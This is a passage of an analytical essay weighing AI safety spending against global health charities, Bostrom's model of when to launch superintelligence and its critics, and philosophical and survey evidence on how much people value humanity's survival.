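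Lewis's cost per life is about 250 times Lifland's. Lifland assumed ten times as much risk as Lewis did. He also assumed that $3 billion would permanently remove 1% of it, while Lewis assumed this would take $1 billion every year of the century, or $100 billion in total. Both give present people the same moral weight, so the whole difference comes from their guesses about the facts.

### When does the ranking reverse?

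More recent estimates of what AI safety money achieves haven't narrowed the range much. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, written a few years ago but published only recently, assumes that the field as a whole has employed 300 to 10,000 researchers for an average of three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 each per year, and has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. On these assumptions, lowering the risk by 0.01 points costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. If every existential catastrophe means extinction, that is about $2 to $1,500 per present life saved in expectation, and even the top of that range is less than it costs GiveWell's charities to save a life.

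The range doesn't include the worst combination of inputs, though. With 10,000 researchers, the highest costs, the longest careers and the smallest effect, a reduction of 0.01 points costs $10.5 billion, or $12,800 per life. Even the smallest effect is based only on the author's judgment that the field must have achieved something. The author acknowledges that AI safety work may have done harm overall by alerting less scrupulous companies to how powerful AI could become.

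*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* concludes that a new researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. But that estimate counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, the equivalent donation falls to roughly $460,000 a year, which is still three to seven times the cost of employing a researcher. Its author has since found errors in the post, including a 0.75% catastrophe risk attributed to a group of forecasters who had actually estimated 25%, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.

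The next table converts the main estimates into the same units, assuming 8.2 billion people alive, constant returns and no adjustment for age. It includes the two charities to show where the ranking changes.

| Estimate | Cut in risk from $1 billion | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, all causes of extinction | 1 in 770,000 | $94,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100,000 | $12,200 |
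| *Break-even with bed nets* | 1 in 45,000 | $5,500 |
| *Break-even with vitamin A* | 1 in 29,000 | $3,500 |
| *Thresholds*, expensive end | 1 in 12,500 | $1,500 |
| Todd, second percentage point | 1 in 10,000 | $1,200 |
| Lifland | 1 in 3,000 | $370 |
| Todd, first percentage point | 1 in 1,000 | $120 |

Vitamin A would overtake AI safety if AI safety spending achieved only about a tenth of what Lifland assumed. If the catastrophe is ten years away and the donor counts years of life, vitamin A would overtake it even if that spending achieved a fifth.

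A lower estimate of the risk can also change the ranking, even if tractability stays the same. Lifland used a 10% risk. If the risk is 1%, and $3 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the cost rises to about $3,700 per life, slightly more than for vitamin A but less than for bed nets. At 0.1%, it is about $37,000, far more than for either charity.

How much of the risk $1 billion has to remove to match vitamin A supplements depends on the size of the risk, and on whether the donor counts lives or years of life:

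| Risk of extinction from AI | Counting lives | Counting years, catastrophe in 10 years | Counting years, catastrophe in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.35% | 0.66% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 0.12% | 0.22% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 0.035% | 0.066% | 0.13% |

A donor who thinks the risk of extinction from AI over the next decade is 3% can put AI first if another $1 billion would remove about 1/500 of that risk. That seems achievable while the field is small, and the donor doesn't have to give any weight to future people or favor long shots. If the donor thinks the risk is 0.1%, the $1 billion would have to remove 1/15 of it, and it is hard to see what would justify confidence in that.

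Even a donor who believes the 3% should allow for the quality of the evidence. GiveWell's figures come from years of research and many trials, while the person who came up with the funding target in Lifland's table said much of it came from an afternoon's thinking. Someone who picks the highest of several uncertain estimates will usually pick one that is too optimistic. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, responded to Lifland that AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than the 80,000 Hours figure implied, given the projects available to fund. He thought that AI safety might have to count the value of future people to beat bed nets, though perhaps not to pass a government's test.

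## Could concern for people alive today favour building advanced AI sooner?

Someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI soon as well as a reason to want it safe. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and aging, and an AI far more capable than human scientists might find cures.

In a 2022 comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill worried that people recruited without longtermism might push for faster AI. He called such people "AI-accelerationists" and said that their view was already common in Silicon Valley. He compared the danger to asking people to eat less meat for their health. They may switch from beef to chicken, which causes more animals to suffer because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow.

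Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, although in 2003 he had put safety far ahead of speed. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the common comparison. He counts only people now alive, and asks whether they should want superintelligence built and how long they should wait for it to be made safer.

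### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives people more years in expectation when

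(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be about 33%.

The general formula also allows for life getting better. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

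x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

With 20 extra years and life twice as good, the limit rises from 33% to 67%.

At the levels of risk that most experts estimate, even a small medical benefit would make launching superintelligence better than never launching it. If the risk is 3%, success would have to add 15 months to the average life. If the risk is 10%, it would have to add about four and a half years. But few people want to give up superintelligence forever, and the harder question is how long to wait. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose an indefinite ban, seem to Bostrom to favor building it eventually.

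### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, a launch today would have a probability p₀ of killing everyone, and safety work removes the same fraction g of the remaining risk every year. If r = −ln(1 − g), the delay that gives present people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

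or no delay at all if this comes out negative. The formula is easier to understand when rearranged. People should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%, however high it was at the start. In the model, one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile only if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe outweighs those deaths. At a 50% risk, a year of 10% progress removes five percentage points, so waiting is clearly better. At a 10% risk, it removes one point, which is too little to outweigh the deaths.

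The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The figures in brackets are for people who discount future years of life at 3% a year.

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now (now) | Now (now) | Now (never) | Now (never) |
| 1% | Now (now) | Now (now) | Now (29 years) | 31 years (93 years) |
| 10% | Now (now) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11 years) | 16 years (17 years) |
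| 50% | 7 months (8 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.8 years (4.9 years) |
| 90% | 8 months (8 months) | 1.3 years (1.3 years) | 1.7 years (1.7 years) | 2 years (2 years) |

(The paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31 for a 95% risk and 1% progress. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

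Very fast progress in safety research favors an early launch because researchers soon finish most of the work. Very slow progress does too, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

Discounting favors delay because most of the benefit of a longer life comes centuries from now, while an AI catastrophe would kill people soon. The highest catastrophe risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% without discounting to 44% at a discount rate of 3%, and to about 26% at the 7% rate that US agencies use for public investments. A better life after AI favors launching sooner. With a 50% risk, 10% yearly safety progress and 3% discounting, the best delay falls from 11 years to 6.7 if life after AI would be twice as good,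 and to 4.1 if it would be ten times as good.

### Too many deaths

These delays are probably too short, because people die much faster in the model than in reality. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, while the actual rate is about 0.76%. With 8.2 billion people, a 2.5% rate would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites.

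The average of 40 years is reasonable, but deaths come later than the model assumes because most people now alive are young or middle-aged. Far fewer people would therefore die during a delay of a few years, which makes a large difference when evaluating such a delay but does not affect the choice between now and never. The next table applies Bostrom's formula with both death rates.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches (2.5% die a year) | Launch when risk reaches (0.76% die a year) | Best delay from a 20% risk (2.5%) | Best delay from a 20% risk (0.76%) |
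|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 6% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1% | 0.3% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The 11 years is slightly too long, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The correction also matters less if life after AI would be much better, because waiting then delays that better life even for those who survive the wait. If life would be twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, 10% yearly progress would justify launching at a risk of about 25% with Bostrom's death rate and 16% with the real one.

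Young and old people also have sharply conflicting interests, which an average hides. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so a few years' delay barely lowers her chance of survival. A frail person with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch at a 48% risk if safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that the best date is even earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off.

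### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the work. In one of his examples, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that and 2% from then on. With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and some aversion to risk, no pause before release is worthwhile if the risk starts at 1%, but the best pause is 3.6 months if it starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

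If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, Bostrom's model would often favor hurrying. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, safety work until then would remove 5% of the risk a year, and the risk today is 20%. The model's best plan is then to build AGI immediately and release it 1.3 years later, nearly nine years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach AGI quickly and then take time before releasing it.

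The rates in this example are guesses, and the advice depends on them. If researchers learned less from the finished system than Bostrom expects, there would be less reason to hurry toward it. The plan also requires that whoever has the system is able and willing to keep it contained for a year while competitors catch up. Bostrom says the current leaders are only months ahead.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and make people less willing to pause when it matters. Development could move to less cooperative countries or to the military. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He thinks a leading company that uses its head start to work on safety is less likely to cause these problems than a government moratorium, because the company's pause ends when a rival catches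 up. These problems are reasons to design a pause carefully, but he doesn't say how likely any of them is.

### Would people risk extinction to become richer?

Bostrom's conclusion depends on AI making lives longer. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk people should accept if AI made them richer, with or without also extending their lives. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) explains Jones's model for non-economists and extends it.

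In the simplest model, society can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow by g a year but has a probability δ of killing everyone each year it runs. Society should switch it off when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. Surveys suggest that Americans now value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. If AI brings 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, society should run it until a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption. If the risk is 2%, the threshold is only 5 times, which Americans have already passed, so society should never switch it on.

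How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. The period is shorter because rich people gain little from more money and would lose a great deal by dying.

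Even infinite wealth would not justify a very large risk for such a person. In the second case, today's wellbeing is 6 on a scale capped at 7, so someone whose income would otherwise stay the same should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death. If extra money loses its value even faster, the cap is 6.5 and the limit is one in 13. Both limits are lower if incomes would have grown without AI. In the first case wellbeing has no cap, so infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain death.

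Longer lives change this because, unlike extra income, they don't lose value as people get richer. Suppose AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people discount their own future at 1% a year. The discounted length of life rises from 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years to 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, people should accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for the longer life alone. The full model also gives weight to people born later, but this calculation works for a single person.

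Houlden makes the model more realistic in ways that mostly favor caution. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, people lose less by switching it off. The best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, assuming 10% yearly growth with AI, a 1% yearly extinction risk, and that the value of extra money declines only slowly as people get richer.

Houlden also asks whether to pause AI development first. He assumes that AI brings 30% growth with a 1% yearly risk, and that a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause makes people better off only if extra money keeps most of its value as they get richer, and then only if they discount the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The benefit is at most 3.3% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the pause causes a loss of around 0.4%. If people can choose the length of the pause,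 and each year of waiting reduces the yearly risk by about 10%, it can be worth pausing for five years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.6%, or for as long as 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing is best, so the original results understate the value of pausing.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

The 97% limit looks much worse when the deaths are certain. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that, under the formula, killing 97% of people, chosen at random, would then count as an improvement if it let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42.

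The reader also argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the massacre. About 250 million people would survive the massacre and could rebuild, but the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive. If the two are equally good for people now alive, anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should prefer the massacre, which nearly everyone would find monstrous.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the possibility that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, which is partly why he built the later models. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes were equivalent. That distinction seems right for small risks, but it is less persuasive when the people launching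 the technology expect it to kill everyone.

The objection also applies to the timing model. If launching advanced AI carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch by Bostrom's formula is when the risk is still 32%. The correct death rate lowers this to about 12%, which is less shocking but still high.

### What present people want

People also care about more than how long they will live. Bostrom considers their concern for relatives. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. That may be true among people now alive, but it doesn't account for people's wish to have children later or for humanity to continue.

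Even modest concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the reader who raised the 97% objection also reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. People's remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the model's formula the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. The sacrifice would be smaller at the actual death rate, which already makes a delay of about 11 years best for people who care only about themselves.

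Bostrom told critics in the comments that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He had left the effects on humanity's long-term survival for future work. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper to support acceleration and leave out its qualifications, he agreed that this was plausible.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds these qualifications inadequate. He accuses Bostrom of positioning himself to promote acceleration and then deny having recommended it. Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the other half of the analysis might come too late to matter. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

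Häggström's most important complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have risky surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everybody. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom had answered a similar point in the forum discussion by saying that one can study which choice would serve people's interests without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result.

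### How long would people live?

The 1,400-year life expectancy is an extrapolation from the death rate of healthy young adults, and no treatment has ever stopped a person from aging. Raising the figure changes the best delay much less than lowering it does. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, a life expectancy of a million years shortens Bostrom's delay from 8 months to about 5. If success gives people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay is nearly 11 years, even with Bostrom's high death rate.

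Extra years may also add less value the longer a life already is. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their lifespan or kill them immediately. He considers the view that living much past 70 adds little value, which would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects this view, partly because people judge old age by the illnesses that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

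Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. If death rates fell to those of 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed but before its release, the best pause in Bostrom's main example would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a 50% risk, and to 15 years at a lower discount rate of 1.5%. Some commenters complained that he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. Narrower AI tools could bring some of this progress, so pausing the most powerful systems need not stop medical research. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

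The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. One commenter feared that a few powerful people might get an AI to obey them and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some AI failures are worse than death, people alive today should accept less risk than these calculations suggest.

### Paying for safety and delaying AI

None of this weakens the case for safety spending that causes no delay. If AI succeeds, the people it could have killed would live much longer, so preventing a catastrophe would save more years of life per person, 35 times as many on Bostrom's figures. A government already willing to pay to lower the risk should be willing to pay at least as much once it takes these longer lives into account.

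About one person in 48,000 dies each day. If a successful AI would have prevented nearly all of those deaths, each day of delay is about as bad for people alive today as a one-in-48,000 chance of extinction. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $10 billion program breaks even when it lowers extinction risk by 1 in 65,000. If such a program also delayed AI by 18 hours, the delay would cancel the benefit. If it lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000, it would take a delay of about five days to cancel the benefit. Many safety measures involve some delay, so Lashkari's point that they tend to affect the pace of development matters even more here than for Jones's spending model.

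By the same arithmetic, a six-month pause has to lower the risk by almost 0.4 percentage points to break even. If the risk is 3%, the pause has to remove about an eighth of it, which is a lot but not absurd, especially if researchers use the time to test a finished system. A 20-year pause has to lower the risk by about 14 points even if the death rate doesn't rise, which is impossible if the risk is only 3%.

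Safety research can even lead to an earlier launch without making it safer. In Bostrom's model, people who start with a 40% risk and cut it by 10% a year launch after about seven years, when it reaches 19%. If a breakthrough halves the risk at the start, they launch more than six years sooner, and the risk at launch is still 19%. Present people still gain, because fewer of them die waiting. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly suggests that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish developers should accept even more.

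The present-people case and the astronomical-value case differ most in practice over how long a delay is justified to reduce risk. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of at least 10 million years. In his 2026 model, the same cut is worth a delay of about five months for people now alive, or 16 months with the actual death rate.

A long pause can still be best for people alive today, but only under particular assumptions. At the actual death rate, a delay of roughly 20 years makes sense if the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Someone who puts the risk at a few percent could defend a pause that long only by arguing that AI will do little to extend lives, that other medicine will extend them anyway, or that people alive today have something at stake besides their own survival.

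## What does valuing humanity's survival add, and can a democracy act on it?

Many people who have never thought about trillions of future lives would still be sorry to see humanity end, and not only because they would die with it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Extinction seems different because nobody would outlive those who died. Someone can think this makes extinction much worse than the deaths alone without thinking that it outweighs everything else.

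### Family, projects and ancestors

People care about their children and grandchildren, including those who haven't been born yet. In the simple population used earlier, where everyone lives to 80, the births that extinction today would prevent over the next 60 years equal three-quarters of the current population (60/80). Someone who counts those lives fully, and no later ones, should value preventing extinction at less than twice what the present-people case implies.

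The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species are personal in this way and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favor ending the species, so our descendants may face a tragic choice. Each generation would have personal reasons not to be the last even if it didn't care about people a million years from now.

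Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argued that people depend on future generations more than they realize. Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. Few people would be indifferent to this. A cancer researcher would have less reason to continue, because a cure might take decades and would then help patients only briefly. People who reform institutions or keep up a tradition would also find much of their work pointless.

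Some of this dismay would be grief for loved ones who die in the collision. To exclude that grief, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one dies early but humanity is dying out because nobody has had a baby for 25 years. He finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread in such a world, and that people might even lose interest in pleasures like food, music and sex. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people there would lose confidence in the value of many activities and see less reason to pursue them.

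If he is right, living people have an interest in humanity's future, and that interest counts even for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born. Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four objections to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?*: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause pain or death, and traumatize people. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, who judges acts by whether the people affected could reasonably object to them. Despair like that in James's novel would presumably count as trauma.

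This reason applies less well to a sudden AI catastrophe, because people who had no warning would not spend decades despairing that humanity had no future. But Scheffler also seems to think that our activities would have less point if humanity were about to end, whether or not we knew it. In his example, a powerful being could either restore humanity's future or give us a drug that makes us falsely believe in one. Most people would not think the drug was just as good.

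Mark Johnston discussed this argument in Boston Review, in a review of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of Scheffler's lectures. He noted that our need for successors may extend only a few generations, so it might not give us a reason to prevent a disaster in 500 years. He also rejected Scheffler's claim that it matters more to us that future strangers come into existence than that the people we love survive, since the Big Bang was also necessary for everything we value and nobody cares about it more than about their family.

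In a passage on Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, Ord writes that neglecting existential risk might "wrong not only the people of the future, but the people of the past". Earlier generations trusted their heirs to continue their work, and extinction would betray that trust equally whether an asteroid or a hostile AI caused it. Ord also argues that humanity may have cosmic significance if there is no other intelligent life. That significance is a better reason to stop an asteroid than to stop a hostile AI, since the AI might go on exploring and understanding the universe after killing us.

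Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to keep humanity going. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art might be. The proper response to that kind of value is to preserve the thing, not to make as much of it as possible. A museum that protects a painting has no reason to want a trillion copies. So someone can accept the second reason and still be unmoved by estimates of how many people the galaxy could hold.

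Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts opinions on extinction into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example because it kills people. Further-loss views also count what disappears with humanity as a loss, and pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us. By this classification, Frick and Bostrom both hold further-loss views, although Bostrom considers the loss astronomical and Frick need not. How much to spend depends more on the size of the loss than on which category a view belongs to.

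### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people see a further loss. Participants ranked three outcomes adapted from a thought experiment by Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers classed people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

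In the main study, the researchers randomly gave 1,251 British people one of five versions of the question. Only 23% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to remember the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover unless everyone died. It rose to 77% when they also said that survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. In the other two versions, the victims were zebras, or the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them.

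Schubert and colleagues repeated the test with 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
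| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The pattern held up well, except that the American result for sterility wasn't clearly different from the plain version. The percentages leave out everyone who gave another ranking, however. As shares of all the British participants in each group, 23%, 50% and 77% become 19%, 39% and 67%. (By coincidence, these match the American column.)

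The reminder also came close to stating the argument, so some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. The version with the very good future guaranteed that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, which people reading the plain version may have doubted. It also added that extinction would destroy all knowledge and culture. These results show that many people accept the reasoning when someone presents it to them, but not that they would still accept it a month later or pay to act on it.

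Schubert and colleagues asked about an animal species because they expected people to focus less on the immediate harm when the victims weren't human, and they chose zebras because losing them would have little effect on people. But many people may also think a species is worth preserving for its own sake, which is close to Frick's view of humanity.

A person can also believe that extinction involves a large loss beyond the deaths and still fail this test. Suppose near-extinction is bad only because of the deaths. Going from no deaths to 80% means 6.6 billion deaths, and going from 80% to 100% means 1.6 billion more. To find the last step worse, someone has to think that the end of humanity adds a loss equal to more than about 4.9 billion deaths. Someone who put that loss at 4 billion would count as not finding extinction uniquely bad, while someone who put it at 6 billion would pass, even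 though that is far less than the astronomical-value case assumes.

More recent surveys didn't repeat the three-outcome test. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese people between 2022 and 2024. Between 66% and 70% said extinction within about a century would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two go beyond harm to the living, but neither requires a view about how many people could exist.

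How much priority Americans give to reducing extinction risk depends a lot on how the question is asked. When asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% to be the top priority.

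Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. They first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority. This lowered the median risk of human extinction that participants thought would justify top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare or education. A 10 to 15 minute lesson in expected value didn't change priorities either. So most people seem to think that extinction is bad and worth preventing without accepting that its huge stakes put it above everything else.

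### Does the astronomical-value case prove too much?

A government that accepted the astronomical-value case would want to spend more on AI safety, but Shulman and Thornley object that the case would also justify imposing extreme burdens on citizens for minute reductions in risk. The government could pay scientists in slightly dangerous fields large salaries to do something else. It could build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and fund them by taxing consumption and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation could also deny people new treatments for disease.

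Their cautious figures put the survival of every living American at about $1,200 trillion, which shows how quickly the price rises. The next table extends this to people who also count a further loss from extinction, measured in lives per person now alive. One life per person is about 80 years of births in the simple population. The table gives the cut in extinction risk that would justify a $10 billion program, and the cut that would justify spending a year's GDP, or about $30 trillion.

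| Further loss for each person alive | $10 billion breaks even | A year's GDP breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 39 |
| 1 life | 1 in 235,000 | 1 in 78 |
| 10 lives | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 430 |
| 10,000 lives | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 390,000 |

Counting 10,000 future lives for each person alive today is close to the example from Greaves and colleagues, which has 100 trillion future people. On that assumption, Americans should give up a year's income to lower the risk by 1 in 390,000, which is what Shulman and Thornley mean by overshooting. Counting the loss of only one further life per person doubles a program's value without requiring such a sacrifice.

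Ord disputed the objection in an online exchange with Thornley about the chapter. He argued that, on many moral views, it is especially bad for one generation to end humanity. A person might be moved by the thought of a chain of 10,000 generations and not want theirs to be the one that breaks it. Ord would call that person a longtermist, and saw no reason why holding such a view should require endless sacrifice.

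He thought even people who give future lives equal weight could avoid overshooting. Most of us think people in other countries matter equally, but we don't conclude that our government should impoverish us to help them. Morality may limit how much a state can force some people to give up for others, whenever those others live. Longtermists can also allow for the possibility that they are wrong and consider what voters will tolerate.

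Ord's spending proposals are much less extreme than underground colonies. He had suggested raising world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, so that it exceeded spending on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term target. He compared this with the $400 billion package, which is about 1.3% of a year's American GDP. Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion would be spread over a decade. Over that period, spending 1% of GDP every year would cost the United States more than seven times as much as the package.

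Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't justify too much spending, but he objected that they don't show where a government should stop. An official needs to know how much a program must reduce the risk, for each $1 billion it costs, to be worth funding, and respect for an unbroken chain of generations doesn't provide that number.

That reply is fair but less damaging than it sounds. A government could use the table if it settled on a further loss of, say, one life or ten. Concern for grandchildren suggests a figure below one, though, and duties to ancestors and the value of humanity itself don't suggest any figure. But governments set many budgets, including most of their defense budgets, without putting a dollar value on what they protect. They can act on a moral reason without giving it an exact dollar value, although they may find it harder to say when they have done enough.

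Ord and Thornley also disagreed about what makes a policy "democratically unacceptable". In the chapter, the phrase describes a policy that no democratic government could adopt and keep going. Ord thought it wrongly suggested that speaking up for future people was undemocratic. Voters elect leaders to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and they often admire leaders who see a moral issue before the public does, as some did over slavery.

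Thornley said he had no objection to such advocacy, only to imposing policies that cost far more than citizens are willing to pay. He and Ord agreed that halving incomes to reduce existential risk by one in a million would be wrong. Ord described a $10 million safety policy that saves only a tenth of a life on average. Governments pass rules this inefficient all the time, and neither considered the policy undemocratic. Thornley concluded that a policy is undemocratic only if its cost exceeds what citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large total amount. By that standard, overspending on AI safety by a few billion dollars would be wasteful but not undemocratic.

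### Where the policies differ

Refuges show most clearly how believing that extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths it causes can change a decision. A refuge is a large bunker with enough supplies for some people to survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. Suppose one would save 10,000 Americans who would otherwise die in a global catastrophe. If the chance of such a catastrophe this decade is 1.85%, the refuge saves 185 lives in expectation. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, saving those lives is worth about $660 million, or $66,000 for each place in the refuge. That probably wouldn't pay for a bunker where people could live for years.

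A strong longtermist has reason to support refuges, because 10,000 survivors could save almost everything that matters on that view. Someone who values humanity for its own sake should also support them, because a small group can preserve the species. But a person who mainly cares about their own grandchildren gains little from a refuge unless their family has a place inside. So people who agree that extinction is worse than the deaths alone can still disagree about whether to build refuges.

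Refuges are also much more useful against plagues and nuclear winter than against AI, because an AI trying to kill everyone would probably search for them. So the clearest example of a policy whose justification depends on more than the interests of people alive today has little to do with the risk from AI.

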